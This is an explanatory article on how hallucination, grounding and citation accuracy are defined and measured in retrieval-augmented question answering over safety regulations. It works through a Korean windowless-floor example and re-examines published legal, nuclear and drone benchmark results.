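# Hallucination and grounding in retrieval-augmented question answering over safety regulations: evaluation criteria and what they measure

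## How question answering over regulations works and where it fails

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to a question in a collection of documents, and a language model writes an answer from those passages. Organisations now use RAG on fire codes, nuclear and aviation rules, drug regulations and workplace safety law. Without the passages, a model can draw only on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which may be patchy or out of date. Retrieval allows the model to quote the rule, which the user can then look up.

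Sellers of legal research software have advertised retrieval-augmented generation as a cure for hallucination, a loose term for false or unsupported statements. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. The models have improved since, but there is still no agreement on exactly what such a percentage counts.

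### The windowless floor

South Koreans can send questions about fire rules to the National Fire Agency through a government petition portal. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected 876 of these questions, with the agency's replies, for the SearchFireSafety test set. One petitioner asked about the second floor of a building, with a total floor area of 1,015 square metres. An open-air corridor runs along one side, and the inner walls have no windows. The petitioner wanted to know whether the floor area used to decide if this is a "windowless floor" extends to the outer edge of the corridor or stops at the inner wall.

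The reply can make a large financial difference, because a windowless floor must have extensive equipment such as sprinklers. Article 2 of the decree on fire-fighting systems defines a windowless floor as one above ground whose qualifying openings add up to no more than 1/30 of its floor area. An opening qualifies only if, among other conditions, a circle 50 centimetres across can pass through it. For a floor of 1,015 square metres, the threshold is about 33.8 square metres of openings. Article 2 contains no method for measuring floor area and refers instead to Article 119(1)3 of a different decree, issued under the Building Act, which uses the area enclosed by the centrelines of walls, columns or similar partitions. The agency therefore replied that the floor should be measured to the centrelines and not to the inner wall surface, whether or not the corridor is open to the outside.

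### What makes regulations hard

The most obvious difficulty is delegation, where higher laws leave the details to lower ones. Korean fire law runs from act to enforcement decree to enforcement rule to technical standard, with principles at the top and most of the numbers at the bottom. People tend to phrase questions in the vocabulary of the upper levels. Chae and colleagues call the result a "statutory retrieval gap", in which the passage with the answer falls below a threshold of similarity to the question, although it is only a few citation steps from a passage that the search did match. Laws also refer to other laws, as with the windowless floor, and to their own earlier articles. A reference such as "the preceding Article" loses its meaning when the article containing it is separated from the rest of the law. The problem also occurs outside fire law. *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues,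 2024) presents 27,869 questions built from Abu Dhabi's financial regulations, and about 6,700 of them depend on two or more passages.

Exceptions are harder to spot. The SearchFireSafety example prints only the opening sentence of Article 119(1)3. In the July 2016 English text of the *Enforcement Decree of the Building Act*, that sentence continues with "Provided, That" and a long list of special cases. For a balcony "or similar", the floor area is its total area minus 1.5 metres times the length of the longest outer wall it adjoins. If an open corridor 2 metres deep and 30 metres long fell under this item, 15 of its 60 square metres would count. The agency's reply, as Chae and colleagues print it, does not mention the item, so even the official answer leaves open whether it applies. Other exceptions are in separate articles. The National Fire Agency (2024) decree on fire-fighting systems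 has one article on the systems that buildings must have, another on exemptions where a similar system exists, and a third on kinds of building that may go without particular systems. Magesh and colleagues add that a model may follow the general rule even when the search has found the exception, because its training data may contain far more text about the rule.

In English-language rules, "shall" normally marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation, and both can appear on the same page. The Tokyo Fire Department's standards for reviewing buildings also mix binding requirements with the department's own advice. A small black diamond marks the advice, which imposes no duty on owners or designers and depends on their voluntary cooperation. If software drops the diamond when it extracts the text, the advice reads as a binding requirement.

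Some rules are not machine-readable text. Chae and colleagues found tables and formulas stored as images in about 2% of provisions, and detailed annexes in PDF files. The text also changes often. The 2016 edition of the Building Act decree lists fifteen amendments to Article 119(1) in just over seven years, so an index can easily hold a version that no longer applies.

### From documents to an answer

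A system first has to extract the text from its files and divide it into passages. For SearchFireSafety, Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe the images and PDFs, corrected the transcripts by hand, and divided 131 statutes and regulations into 4,467 passages by article, paragraph and item. In *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, engineers at the Canadian electricity producer Ontario Power Generation, describe starting with a cruder method, cutting filings to the province's energy regulator into chunks of 500 to 800 tokens (words or pieces of words). A cut at a fixed length can fall between the centreline rule and its balcony exception. Cutting by article avoids that, though the two decrees still end up in separate passages. Transcription errors are worse in one respect, because an answer can repeat an error, such as 1/20 for 1/30, and still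 match its source.

The next step is to build an index, which typically stores each passage's words, labels such as the name of the law and its date, and an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Chae and colleagues also stored the links between provisions, taking them from hyperlinks on the official law website and using a text-matching program to catch references like "the preceding Article". If a document is missing from the index or has the wrong date, the finished answer will not show it.

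When a question arrives, the search compares it with the index by keywords, by embeddings or by both. The Ontario system uses a weighted sum:

score = α × similarity of meaning + (1 − α) × keyword match

Here α sets the balance between the two, and a filter removes passages from the wrong filing or year. On the petitioner's question, Article 2 of the fire decree should score well because it contains both "windowless floor" and "floor area". Article 119 of the Building Act decree has much less in common with the question. Missing a relevant passage is a common failure. Chae and colleagues tried two embedding models, and the better one placed only 54% of the relevant passages in its top ten.

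Ranking decides which of the candidates the language model will see. Many systems use a second model that reads the question and each candidate together and re-sorts the list. Chae and colleagues instead use the citation links. If S is a passage's similarity to the question, its new score is

S + β × B × (1 − S)

where B is a bonus for being cited by passages that already rank high, reduced when either side of the link cites or attracts citations indiscriminately, and β is 0.3. A passage with a similarity of 0.40 and a bonus of 0.50 rises to 0.49. The factor (1 − S) gives most of the help to passages that match the question poorly, which is where Article 119 is likely to be. If Article 119 still comes twelfth and the system hands over five passages, the definition is lost. Handing over more has its own price. The Ontario system passed on 15,000 to 25,000 tokens per question, and de Costa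 and colleagues report that irrelevant text makes the key facts harder for a model to pick out, besides costing money and time.

In later versions of the Ontario system, the model runs the search itself. It reads about five chunks, rewords the query, searches again, and fetches a whole document when the chunks point to one. If a chunk contains "calculated pursuant to Article 119", the model can search for Article 119. It can also stop too early, or use more resources on fruitless searches than the simple system would have used on its one long list.

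The model then writes the answer, which can be wrong even when all the right passages have been retrieved. It may leave out a condition, blend two rules, change "should" to "must", or fill a gap from parametric knowledge. The system adds citations during or after the writing, and these can also be wrong. For example, an answer might give the centreline rule but cite Article 2 of the fire decree, which does not contain it. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool attributed a statement to a nonexistent paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules.

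### Grounded and correct

A claim is a single checkable statement in an answer. It is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, and correct if it is true according to the regulations in force. A claim can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, and the windowless floor example includes a case of each.

| | What the search returned | What the answer states |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and correct | Both articles, complete | The 1/30 test uses floor area as Article 119(1)3 of the Building Act decree defines it. |
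| Correct, not grounded | Article 2 of the fire decree only | The general rule measures floor area to the centrelines of walls and columns. |
| Grounded, not correct | Article 119(1)3, cut off after its first sentence | A balcony three metres deep adds nothing, because floor area ends at the centreline of the wall. |
| Neither | Both articles, complete | Floor area is the usable space between the inner wall surfaces. |

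The balcony answer is the dangerous one because comparing it with the retrieved text reveals no error, even though half of that balcony counts under the exception that the cut removed. The correct but ungrounded answer does no immediate harm, but *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) still treats it as a failure because users cannot check it against the sources and because relying on parametric knowledge will produce errors wherever that knowledge is wrong.

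### What studies count as hallucination

Commey defines hallucination as a plausible but factually incorrect statement. This definition excludes answers that are correct but unsupported, although a later example in the same work applies the word to content missing from the retrieved text. Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, give a broad count of claims that the evidence contradicts or fails to support, and a strict count of contradicted claims only. Chae and colleagues use the word for, among other things, any definite answer that a model gives after they have withheld a passage it needs.

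| | Correct, not grounded | Grounded, not correct | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commey | No | Yes | Yes |
| Magesh and colleagues | Only with a false claim of support | Yes | Yes |
| Das and colleagues, broad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Das and colleagues, strict | Only if the evidence contradicts it | No | Only if the evidence contradicts it |
| Chae and colleagues, passage withheld | Yes | Cannot arise | Yes |

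*Gaps or Hallucinations?* (2024) casts the net wider still and includes incoherent and irrelevant text.

Chae and colleagues turned the two Korean decrees into a multiple-choice question about how to measure floor area. When the model is given both passages, the correct answer is the centreline option. When it is given only the fire decree, the correct answer is that the question cannot be answered. They count the centreline option as a hallucination in this second case, even though it states the law accurately, whereas Commey's definition would accept it.

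Hallucination rates vary just as much with the counting method. Das and colleagues tested eight systems on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and on a French-language civil code. One system, which paired E5 embedding search with GPT-5, hallucinated in 36.2% of its GDPR answers by the broad count and 5.3% by the strict one. The broad figure falls to 5.6% when claims are counted instead of answers, because one bad claim is enough to make a long answer count as hallucinated. The broad count should include every contradicted claim, so the strict rate should never exceed the broad rate. But it does in five of the sixteen pairs. For keyword search with GPT-5 on the civil code, the broad rate is 8.3% and the strict rate is 16.6%. The two rates are very unlikely to be based on the same labels, so the gap between them is at best a rough guide to how many errors are unsupported rather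 than contradicted.

### How graders reach a verdict

A person or program has to assign each claim to a cell. Test makers usually start with a reference answer, which they treat as correct, such as the fire agency's reply to the petitioner. This standard of correctness is only as good as the answer its author wrote, and the balcony exception shows how an official reply can be incomplete.

An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If the first text is the centreline rule, the model should label "floor area stops at the inner wall surface" a contradiction and "this floor needs sprinklers" neutral. Gokhan and colleagues run such a model on each passage sentence paired with each answer sentence. Used this way, the model measures grounding but does not check whether the passage is still the law.

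An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's answers according to written instructions. Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the agency's reply and the system's answer, and asked it to output 1 if the answer was factually correct and comprehensive enough compared with the reply, and 0 if not. A judge can grade grounding instead if it is given the retrieved passages in place of the reply.

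No single score covers all the ways these systems fail, so evaluators use separate criteria. They check whether the retrieved text supports each claim and whether the cited passage does. They also look for contradictions and omitted obligations. They remove the evidence to see whether the system abstains, and they compare its stated confidence with its actual error rate. Answers that pass every comparison with the retrieved text still need checking against the regulations in force. The graders and test sets also need checking.

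## Grounding: whether the retrieved text supports each claim

A grounding check uses only the answer and the retrieved passages, so an organisation can run it on live questions as well as on a test set. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure and calls the resulting score faithfulness.

### The faithfulness score

An LLM first breaks the answer into short statements that each make one point. A second prompt gives an LLM judge the retrieved passages and the list of statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each. The score is

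faithfulness = claims that the passages support / all claims in the answer

Splitting the answer into claims seems to make the judge more accurate. Es and colleagues had people choose the more faithful of two answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Claim-by-claim scoring matched people's choices 95% of the time, against 72% when ChatGPT gave each answer a mark out of ten. The pairs were easy to tell apart, though, because ChatGPT had written one answer from the page and the other without it.

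To illustrate the arithmetic with the windowless floor example, suppose the search returns Article 2 of the fire decree but misses Article 119 of the Building Act decree, and the model's answer contains five claims.

| Claim | Does Article 2 support it? |
|---|---|
| A windowless floor is one above ground whose qualifying openings total no more than 1/30 of its floor area. | Yes |
| An opening qualifies only if a circle 50 centimetres across can pass through it. | Yes |
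| For a floor of 1,015 square metres, the threshold is about 33.8 square metres. | Yes, by arithmetic |
| A decree under the Building Act supplies the method for measuring floor area. | Yes |
| That method measures to the centrelines of the walls. | No |

Faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. The unsupported claim is the only one that answers the petitioner's question about how to measure the floor, but the formula gives it the same weight as the claim about the size of the circle. If the model had written "inner wall surfaces" instead of "centrelines", the claim would be false and the score would still be 0.8. Adding five accurate details from Article 2 would raise the score to 0.9. Deleting the unsupported claim would raise it to 1.0 but leave the petitioner's question unanswered.

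Whether a claim counts as supported can depend on whether the judge reads the passages together or separately. *Ragas* counts a claim as supported if the judge can infer it from the passages taken together. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) compared each statement with one document at a time, because the judge could not take in all of them at once. This is risky for regulations, where a claim may rely on more than one article. The claim "the windowless-floor test measures floor area to the centrelines" needs Article 2 for the test and Article 119 for the centrelines, so a judge who sees one article at a time could reject it even when the search has found both.

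### Context recall

Faithfulness cannot reveal that the search missed something. Context recall can, at the price of needing a reference answer:

context recall = claims in the reference answer that the passages support / all claims in the reference answer

The fire agency's reply contains two main claims, that the Building Act decree defines the floor area and that this area is measured to the centrelines. Article 2 supports only the first, so context recall is 0.5. The calculation does not use the model's answer.

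*ragR* (2026), a paper on evaluation software, points out that the two scores are most useful together. An answer with a faithfulness of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5 suggests that the model kept to its passages but the search did not find enough evidence. If the scores are reversed, the search probably found the evidence but the model made claims it did not support.

Recall covers only what the reference answer contains. The agency's reply leaves out the balcony exception, so recall would still be 1.0 if the retrieved passage were missing that exception too. Evaluators also cannot compute recall for a user's new question, because it has no reference answer yet.

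### Counting claims or counting answers

A small share of unsupported claims can affect a large share of answers. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, and claims fail independently, then the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2% and ten claims, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With twenty claims it is about 33%.

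The August 2026 study of legal systems by Das and colleagues provides the data to test the formula. They paired two search methods, keywords and embeddings, with four language models and reported the average number of claims per answer, along with both rates. The table applies the formula to five of their sixteen results.

| System and source of law | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers affected, by the formula | Answers affected, as measured |
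|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords + GPT-5, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| Keywords + Mixtral-8x7B, GDPR | 10.1 | 3.4% | 29% | 20.1% |
| Embeddings + GPT-4, GDPR | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| Keywords + GPT-4, GDPR | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% |
| Keywords + Llama3-8B, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 45.8% |

The formula's figure is too high in fifteen of the sixteen cases, probably because errors cluster. A model that misreads a question may make several bad claims in one answer and none in the next. Differences in answer length also contribute to the overestimate. The formula is fairly close for systems with few errors but badly off for the weakest ones.

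The first three systems in the table have identical answer-level rates, although GPT-5 with keyword search made half as many errors per claim as the other two. It wrote much longer answers, which gave it more chances to fail. It hallucinated in 1.5% of its claims and 20.1% of its answers, and someone could truthfully report either figure as its hallucination rate. The answer-level figure is closer to the risk for someone who will act on the whole answer, but someone who checks every claim against the text may care more about the claim-level figure.

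Neither figure shows how many hallucinated claims the worst answers contained. Most affected answers contained only one, but GPT-5 with embedding search produced one GDPR answer with eight and one civil-code answer with nine.

### What the legal study left out of its count

Das and colleagues define hallucination broadly, to cover every unsupported claim, but the rates they publish appear to measure something narrower. All sixteen claim-level rates are identical to the hallucination figures in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which introduced the test set. In that paper, a claim counts as a hallucination only if neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer supports it. A correct claim that the model supplied from parametric knowledge is therefore not counted if the reference answer contains it.

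The benchmark paper's results for GPT-5 with embedding search on the GDPR show how much this matters. The claims in an average answer divide as follows.

| | Reference answer supports the claim | Reference answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Passages support the claim | 50.9% | 34.8% |
| Passages do not | 8.6% | 5.6% |

The published hallucination rate is 5.6%, the figure in the last cell. The passages don't support about 14% of claims, the total of the bottom row. This larger figure is the relevant one for judging whether users can check an answer against its sources.

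The 34.8% is harder to interpret. Das and colleagues call these claims incorrect and conclude that models tend to misread or overgeneralise from relevant passages. Some models probably do, but the figure also includes any true details missing from the reference answer, and the calculation does not separate these from errors.

Context recall points to another problem on the civil code, where some errors blamed on the weaker language models may have come from the search. Keyword search with Llama3-8B and with Mixtral had the worst answer-level rates there, 45.8% and 41.1%, against 15.5% with GPT-4 and 8.3% with GPT-5. Context recall was also lower for the first pair, at about 65% against about 91% for the second. Recall depends on the search and the reference answer, and all four systems supposedly ran the same keyword search on the same text, so their recall should have been nearly equal.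 Recall was nearly equal for the four systems with embedding search, at 79% to 81%. The weaker models seem to have received worse passages with keyword search.

### Questions with a false premise

Some users ask about rules that do not exist. One test question is about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a good answer has to reject the question's assumption first.

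Each cell below gives the percentage of claims that Das and colleagues counted as hallucinated, followed by the percentage of answers with at least one such claim. The column headings give the number of questions.

| System | GDPR, general (131) | GDPR, factual recall (9) | GDPR, false premise (8) | Civil code, general (137) | Civil code, factual recall (24) | Civil code, false premise (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
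| Keywords + GPT-5 | 1.6 / 22.1 | 2.5 / 11.1 | 0 / 0 | 1.4 / 10.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Embeddings + GPT-5 | 5.9 / 39.7 | 5.6 / 11.1 | 2.1 / 12.5 | 5.6 / 25.6 | 2.1 / 4.2 | 2.5 / 20.0 |
| Embeddings + GPT-4 | 3.0 / 20.6 | 1.9 / 11.1 | 4.4 / 25.0 | 3.8 / 11.0 | 0 / 0 | 6.7 / 20.0 |
| Embeddings + Llama3-8B | 9.3 / 46.6 | 13.9 / 66.7 | 9.4 / 62.5 | 12.5 / 32.9 | 4.2 / 25.0 | 13.3 / 60.0 |

These thirteen questions cannot support Das and colleagues' conclusion that false premises are particularly likely to cause hallucination. On the GDPR, six of the eight systems did better on questions with false premises than on general questions, and a single answer changes the rate by 12.5 points.

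Better evidence comes from a second set of 142 questions, which a legal expert wrote by hand. It has 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 on the civil code. Das and colleagues tested six systems on this set. On the GDPR, all six hallucinated more often on false-premise questions than on general ones, and four did so on the civil code. GPT-5 with keyword search, which had made no errors on the thirteen earlier questions, hallucinated in 30.8% of its false-premise answers on the GDPR and 32.3% on the civil code.

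The same system's overall rate on the civil code rose from 8.3% on the original questions to 33.8% on the expert's, taking it from the best of eight systems to joint second worst of six. Das and colleagues say that the rankings held up across the two sets, but this is only loosely true, in that Llama3-8B generally stayed near the bottom. GPT-4 with embedding search had the lowest rates on the new questions, at 4.2% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the civil code. An organisation choosing from the original results would have picked the wrong system for questions like the expert's.

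The faithfulness score can also penalize a correct answer to a question with a false premise. The correct answer to the registry question includes the claim "the GDPR imposes no such requirement". Even if none of the ten retrieved passages mentions a registry, the rest of the regulation might require one, so a strict judge should mark the claim unsupported. Das and colleagues' count avoids this penalty if the reference answer contains the same denial. A plain faithfulness score lacks this safeguard, so it could give a higher score to an answer that avoids the issue than to one that corrects the user.

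### The NuScale test

In a final safety analysis report, an applicant for a nuclear license describes a reactor and argues that it meets the regulator's requirements. For *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about two chapters of the NuScale reactor's report, which total 512 pages. Seventy questions require facts, 65 require comparisons and 65 require judgments, such as whether a design satisfies a rule. Three-quarters of the questions need more than one piece of evidence, and 120 depend at least partly on tables or drawings.

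Their system starts from the table of contents and works in up to four rounds. In each round, a language model uses the evidence so far to choose whether to list the parts of a section, read one, or run a keyword search. GPT-4.1 then writes the answer from the collected text and images of the relevant pages. An optional step labels the links between pieces of evidence, for example "satisfies" or "violates".

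Jeon and colleagues computed faithfulness and context recall. They also had three LLM judges (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) compare each answer with the reference answer and vote on whether it was correct. They ran the same tests on five other retrieval systems.

| System | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Context recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, with labelled links | 81.0% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
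| Jeon and colleagues, without | 81.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| RAPTOR | 75.5% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| LightRAG | 73.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HippoRAG | 70.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GraphRAG | 49.5% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| PageIndex | 43.5% | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The 81.5% accuracy and 0.93 faithfulness reported in the paper's abstract come from different versions of the system. Labelling the links raised faithfulness by three points but did not improve accuracy. Among the other systems, too, higher faithfulness did not always come with higher accuracy. LightRAG, which searches a graph of the things named in the documents, was far more faithful than RAPTOR, which searches a tree of summaries, but slightly less accurate. PageIndex had twice the faithfulness of GraphRAG but answered fewer questions correctly.

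Accuracy is also a weak measure on the judgment questions, because the reference answer to 98% of them is "Yes". A safety analysis report describes a design that its writers believe complies. The system with labelled links scored 90.8% on these questions, and a program that always answered "Yes" might have scored higher. The system scored 74.3% on the factual questions.

### When grounding and correctness disagree

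Jeon and colleagues called an answer well grounded if its faithfulness and context recall were both at least 0.8. This label agreed with the judges' verdict for 66.2% of answers and disagreed for the other 67, which implies that 198 answers had both a label and a verdict. The paper's breakdown of the errors is enough to fill in the full table of labels against verdicts.

| | Judges accept the answer | Judges reject it |
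|---|---|---|
| Well grounded | 122 | 29 |
| Not well grounded | 38 | 9 |

The judges accepted 122 of the 151 well-grounded answers and 38 of the 47 others, or 81% of each group, so passing the grounding test did not help predict whether the judges would accept an answer. Jeon and colleagues report that the two methods agreed on 66.2% of the answers, and they treat the disagreement as a sign that the methods supply complementary information. That may be so, but two unrelated labels with these totals would also agree 66.2% of the time by chance.

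The judges rejected 29 well-grounded answers. Jeon and colleagues attribute these rejections to differences in wording and give one example. The reference answer puts the volume of the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor coolant, at 578 cubic feet. The system answered that the pressuriser region is 578 cubic feet and its cylindrical section 487. Faithfulness and recall were both 1.0, but the judges rejected the answer, apparently because of the extra detail. The judges look too strict in this case.

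If all 29 are like that, then every well-grounded answer was right and the grounding test was a good guide. But the scores cannot show that a rejected answer was harmless. If the system had left out the first number and given only 487 cubic feet, it would have answered the wrong question. Faithfulness would still be 1.0, because the document contains that figure for the cylindrical section, and recall would still be 1.0, because it does not depend on the answer. Someone who knows the reactor would have to read all 29 to check. The study's name for the group, "Expression / reasoning", suggests that some may be errors of reasoning.

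Jeon and colleagues nevertheless exclude the group when they calculate a "deployment-relevant failure rate" of 4.5%, or 9 answers in 200. This is the lowest rate consistent with the results. The rate is 19% if every rejected answer is counted, and about 12% if half of the 29 excluded answers are real errors. A regulator deciding how much checking the system needs should start from 19% and lower it only as experts clear individual answers.

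The other disagreements are the 38 answers that the judges accepted despite weak grounding. They make up 19% of all 200 questions and about 23% of the 162 that the system answered correctly, although Jeon and colleagues describe them as "19% of correct answers". Jeon and colleagues say these answers also need checking, but the 4.5% figure excludes them. Adding them to the nine failures gives 47 answers, or 23.5% of the test, not counting the disputed 29.

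It is less clear why these 38 answers scored poorly. Jeon and colleagues attribute the scores to low context recall and infer that the model used knowledge beyond the evidence it had collected. That knowledge may have been parametric, or it may have come from the page images, which the model receives only when it writes the answer. If the grounding judge worked from text alone, it would have missed evidence in a drawing that the model had read correctly. The reference answer might also contain details that the question did not call for, which would lower recall without any fault in the search or the answer. For an auditor, reliance on parametric knowledge would be a serious problem, while the other two explanations would mostly be faults in the test.

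The average faithfulness of 0.93 means that about 7% of the claims in a typical answer lacked support. If answers had five claims each and errors fell at random, about 30% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. Jeon and colleagues put hallucination at 1% of questions, but they count only rejected answers with a faithfulness below 0.5. An answer with one unsupported claim out of five would score 0.8, so it would not count.

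### FACTS Grounding

General-purpose grounding tests show how well current models do when no search is involved. Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request it can meet using only that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which has stricter scoring than *Ragas* because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge every answer, and the score is the average of the two pass rates.

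The judges also fail answers that avoid the request. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told only that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The document supports everything in this answer, so the faithfulness formula would give it the highest score.

Of the fifteen models that Cheng and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. The two models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third with 69.9% and 69.6%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Newer models were not always better, and GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0%. By March 2026 the highest score on the public leaderboard was 76.17%, by GPT-5.2, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Nearly a quarter of that model's answers still failed, although it had been given the document.

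These figures count answers instead of claims, which makes them sound much worse than a faithfulness of 0.93. If errors were independent and no answer failed for evasion, a pass rate of 74.2% on answers with twenty claims would correspond to about 1.5% of claims being unsupported.

Scores also depend heavily on the judges. The first version used the same requests but three older models as judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Google DeepMind, 2024). On that version, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8%, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that tracks published results. The drop to 74.2% is probably due more to the new judges and their instructions than to any change in the model. A score from one version is therefore a poor guide to a score from the other.

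Regulatory questions are likely to be harder than the FACTS requests, whose writers were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. The petitioner's question requires legal reasoning across two decrees, and the system has to find both first.

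## Citations: whether the passage cited supports the claim

An answer can have a faithfulness score of 1.0 and still cite the wrong article for every claim, because a claim counts as supported if the support appears anywhere in the retrieved text. Someone checking the answer needs to know which passage to open. An evaluator can check whether the cited passage exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it to write the claim.

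### Whether the passage exists

A program can check that a cited passage exists by looking it up in the index. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) gave Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite retrieved text, about 1,400 questions with five passages each. It never cited a passage number outside the five. A model can still invent a reference when it writes out a paragraph number itself, as Westlaw's tool did with the bankruptcy rules.

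Checking that a citation links to a real case shows little about whether the case supports the claim. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it linked to a real case by a different judge. LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that description by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US school segregation ruling, for every query.

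The essay *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2025 experiment in which people put more trust in answers that had citations, even when the citations were chosen at random. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less.

### Citation precision and recall

Two scores measure support:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

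citation recall = claims with a supporting citation / all claims

Suppose the search finds both articles for the windowless floor question, and the model's answer makes five claims.

| Claim | Article cited | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying openings on a windowless floor total no more than 1/30 of its floor area. | Article 2, fire decree | Yes |
| An opening qualifies only if a circle 50 centimetres across can pass through it. | Article 2, fire decree | Yes |
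| Article 2 takes its method for measuring floor area from a decree under the Building Act. | Article 2, fire decree | Yes |
| That decree measures floor area to the centrelines of the walls. | Article 2, fire decree | No |
| For a floor of 1,015 square metres, the threshold is about 33.8 square metres. | None | |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 0.75. The wrong citation is on the claim the petitioner most needs to check. Three of the five claims have a supporting citation, so recall is 0.6. Faithfulness is 1.0 because the two articles together support everything in the answer.

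Either score is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. If the answer cited both articles after every claim, recall would be 1.0 and precision 0.5. If its only citation were to Article 2 for the 1/30 rule, precision would be 1.0 and recall 0.2.

Precision can also be high when the most important fact has no citation. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice" but none on "three months". All five could be accurate without helping a reader check how long the coma lasts.

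As with faithfulness, a judge who checks one passage at a time may wrongly reject a claim that depends on two articles. An evaluator can instead show the judge all the passages cited for a claim, then remove each in turn to see whether the rest still support the claim.

### Gold passages and the drone assistant

A method that takes less work is to compare citations with a fixed list. The test makers record the passage behind each question, often called the gold passage, and count a citation as right only if it matches. This penalises valid alternatives. A fire agency handbook might quote Article 2 in full, and an answer citing the handbook would score zero even though the user could check the claim there. A regulator may have good reason to prefer the decree, since a handbook is not law, but that preference concerns legal authority and should be scored separately. The method can also be too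 lenient if it doesn't check which claim each citation belongs to. An answer that swapped its citations, giving Article 119 for the 1/30 rule and Article 2 for the centrelines, would still match the list perfectly.

Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, tested an assistant that answers questions about European drone rules. They split the rules by hand into one passage per article or item of guidance and instructed the model to use only the retrieved text. For each gold passage they wrote three questions: one in the passage's own terms, one with synonyms, and one reworked more heavily. They called an answer grounded if the retrieved text supported every sentence and the citations supported the claims.

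| Wording of the question | Gold passage in top ten | Answer grounded | Answer unsupported | Answer used gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage's own terms | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Synonyms | 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Reworked | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

For questions in the passage's own terms, the search ranked the gold passage first every time, but only half of the answers were grounded.

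The sample is tiny, and probably smaller than the paper states. Immordino and colleagues report five passages and fifteen questions, but five questions per row could only produce multiples of 20%. Four passages and twelve questions would fit all the results. The overall retrieval rates of 83.3% and 91.7% are 10/12 and 11/12. The paper also averages the reciprocal of the gold passage's rank. Three first places and one fifth place would give its average of 0.80 for the synonym questions, since (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/5)/4 = 0.80. "Half" therefore probably means two answers out of four, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93%.

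Many of the answers also have no label. Immordino and colleagues defined a third category, "incomplete", but put no answers in it, so the rows add up to only 50%, 50% and 75%. If there were twelve answers, five were grounded, two were unsupported and five had no label. The two unlabelled answers in the first row could be refusals, so the result does not show that half of the answers contained errors.

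The table shows that using the gold passage is neither necessary nor sufficient for an answer to be grounded. On the reworked questions, more answers were grounded than used the gold passage, so at least one was supported by a different passage. On the synonym questions, more answers used the gold passage than were grounded, so at least one used it but was not grounded.

### RAG-QES and the changed number

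Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Nuclear Compliance*, combine a gold-passage check with a measure of similarity in meaning. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro write 220 questions and answers from the sub-clauses of an International Atomic Energy Agency safety standard, then tested four models with the score

RAG-QES = 0.5 × citation accuracy + 0.5 × normalised BERTScore

A citation earns 1 point if it matches the sub-clause, 0.5 if it matches only the broader requirement, and 0 otherwise. BERTScore converts each word of the answer and the reference answer into an embedding, pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. The results ranged from about 0.8 to 1.0, so Hwang and Lee stretched them to fill the scale:

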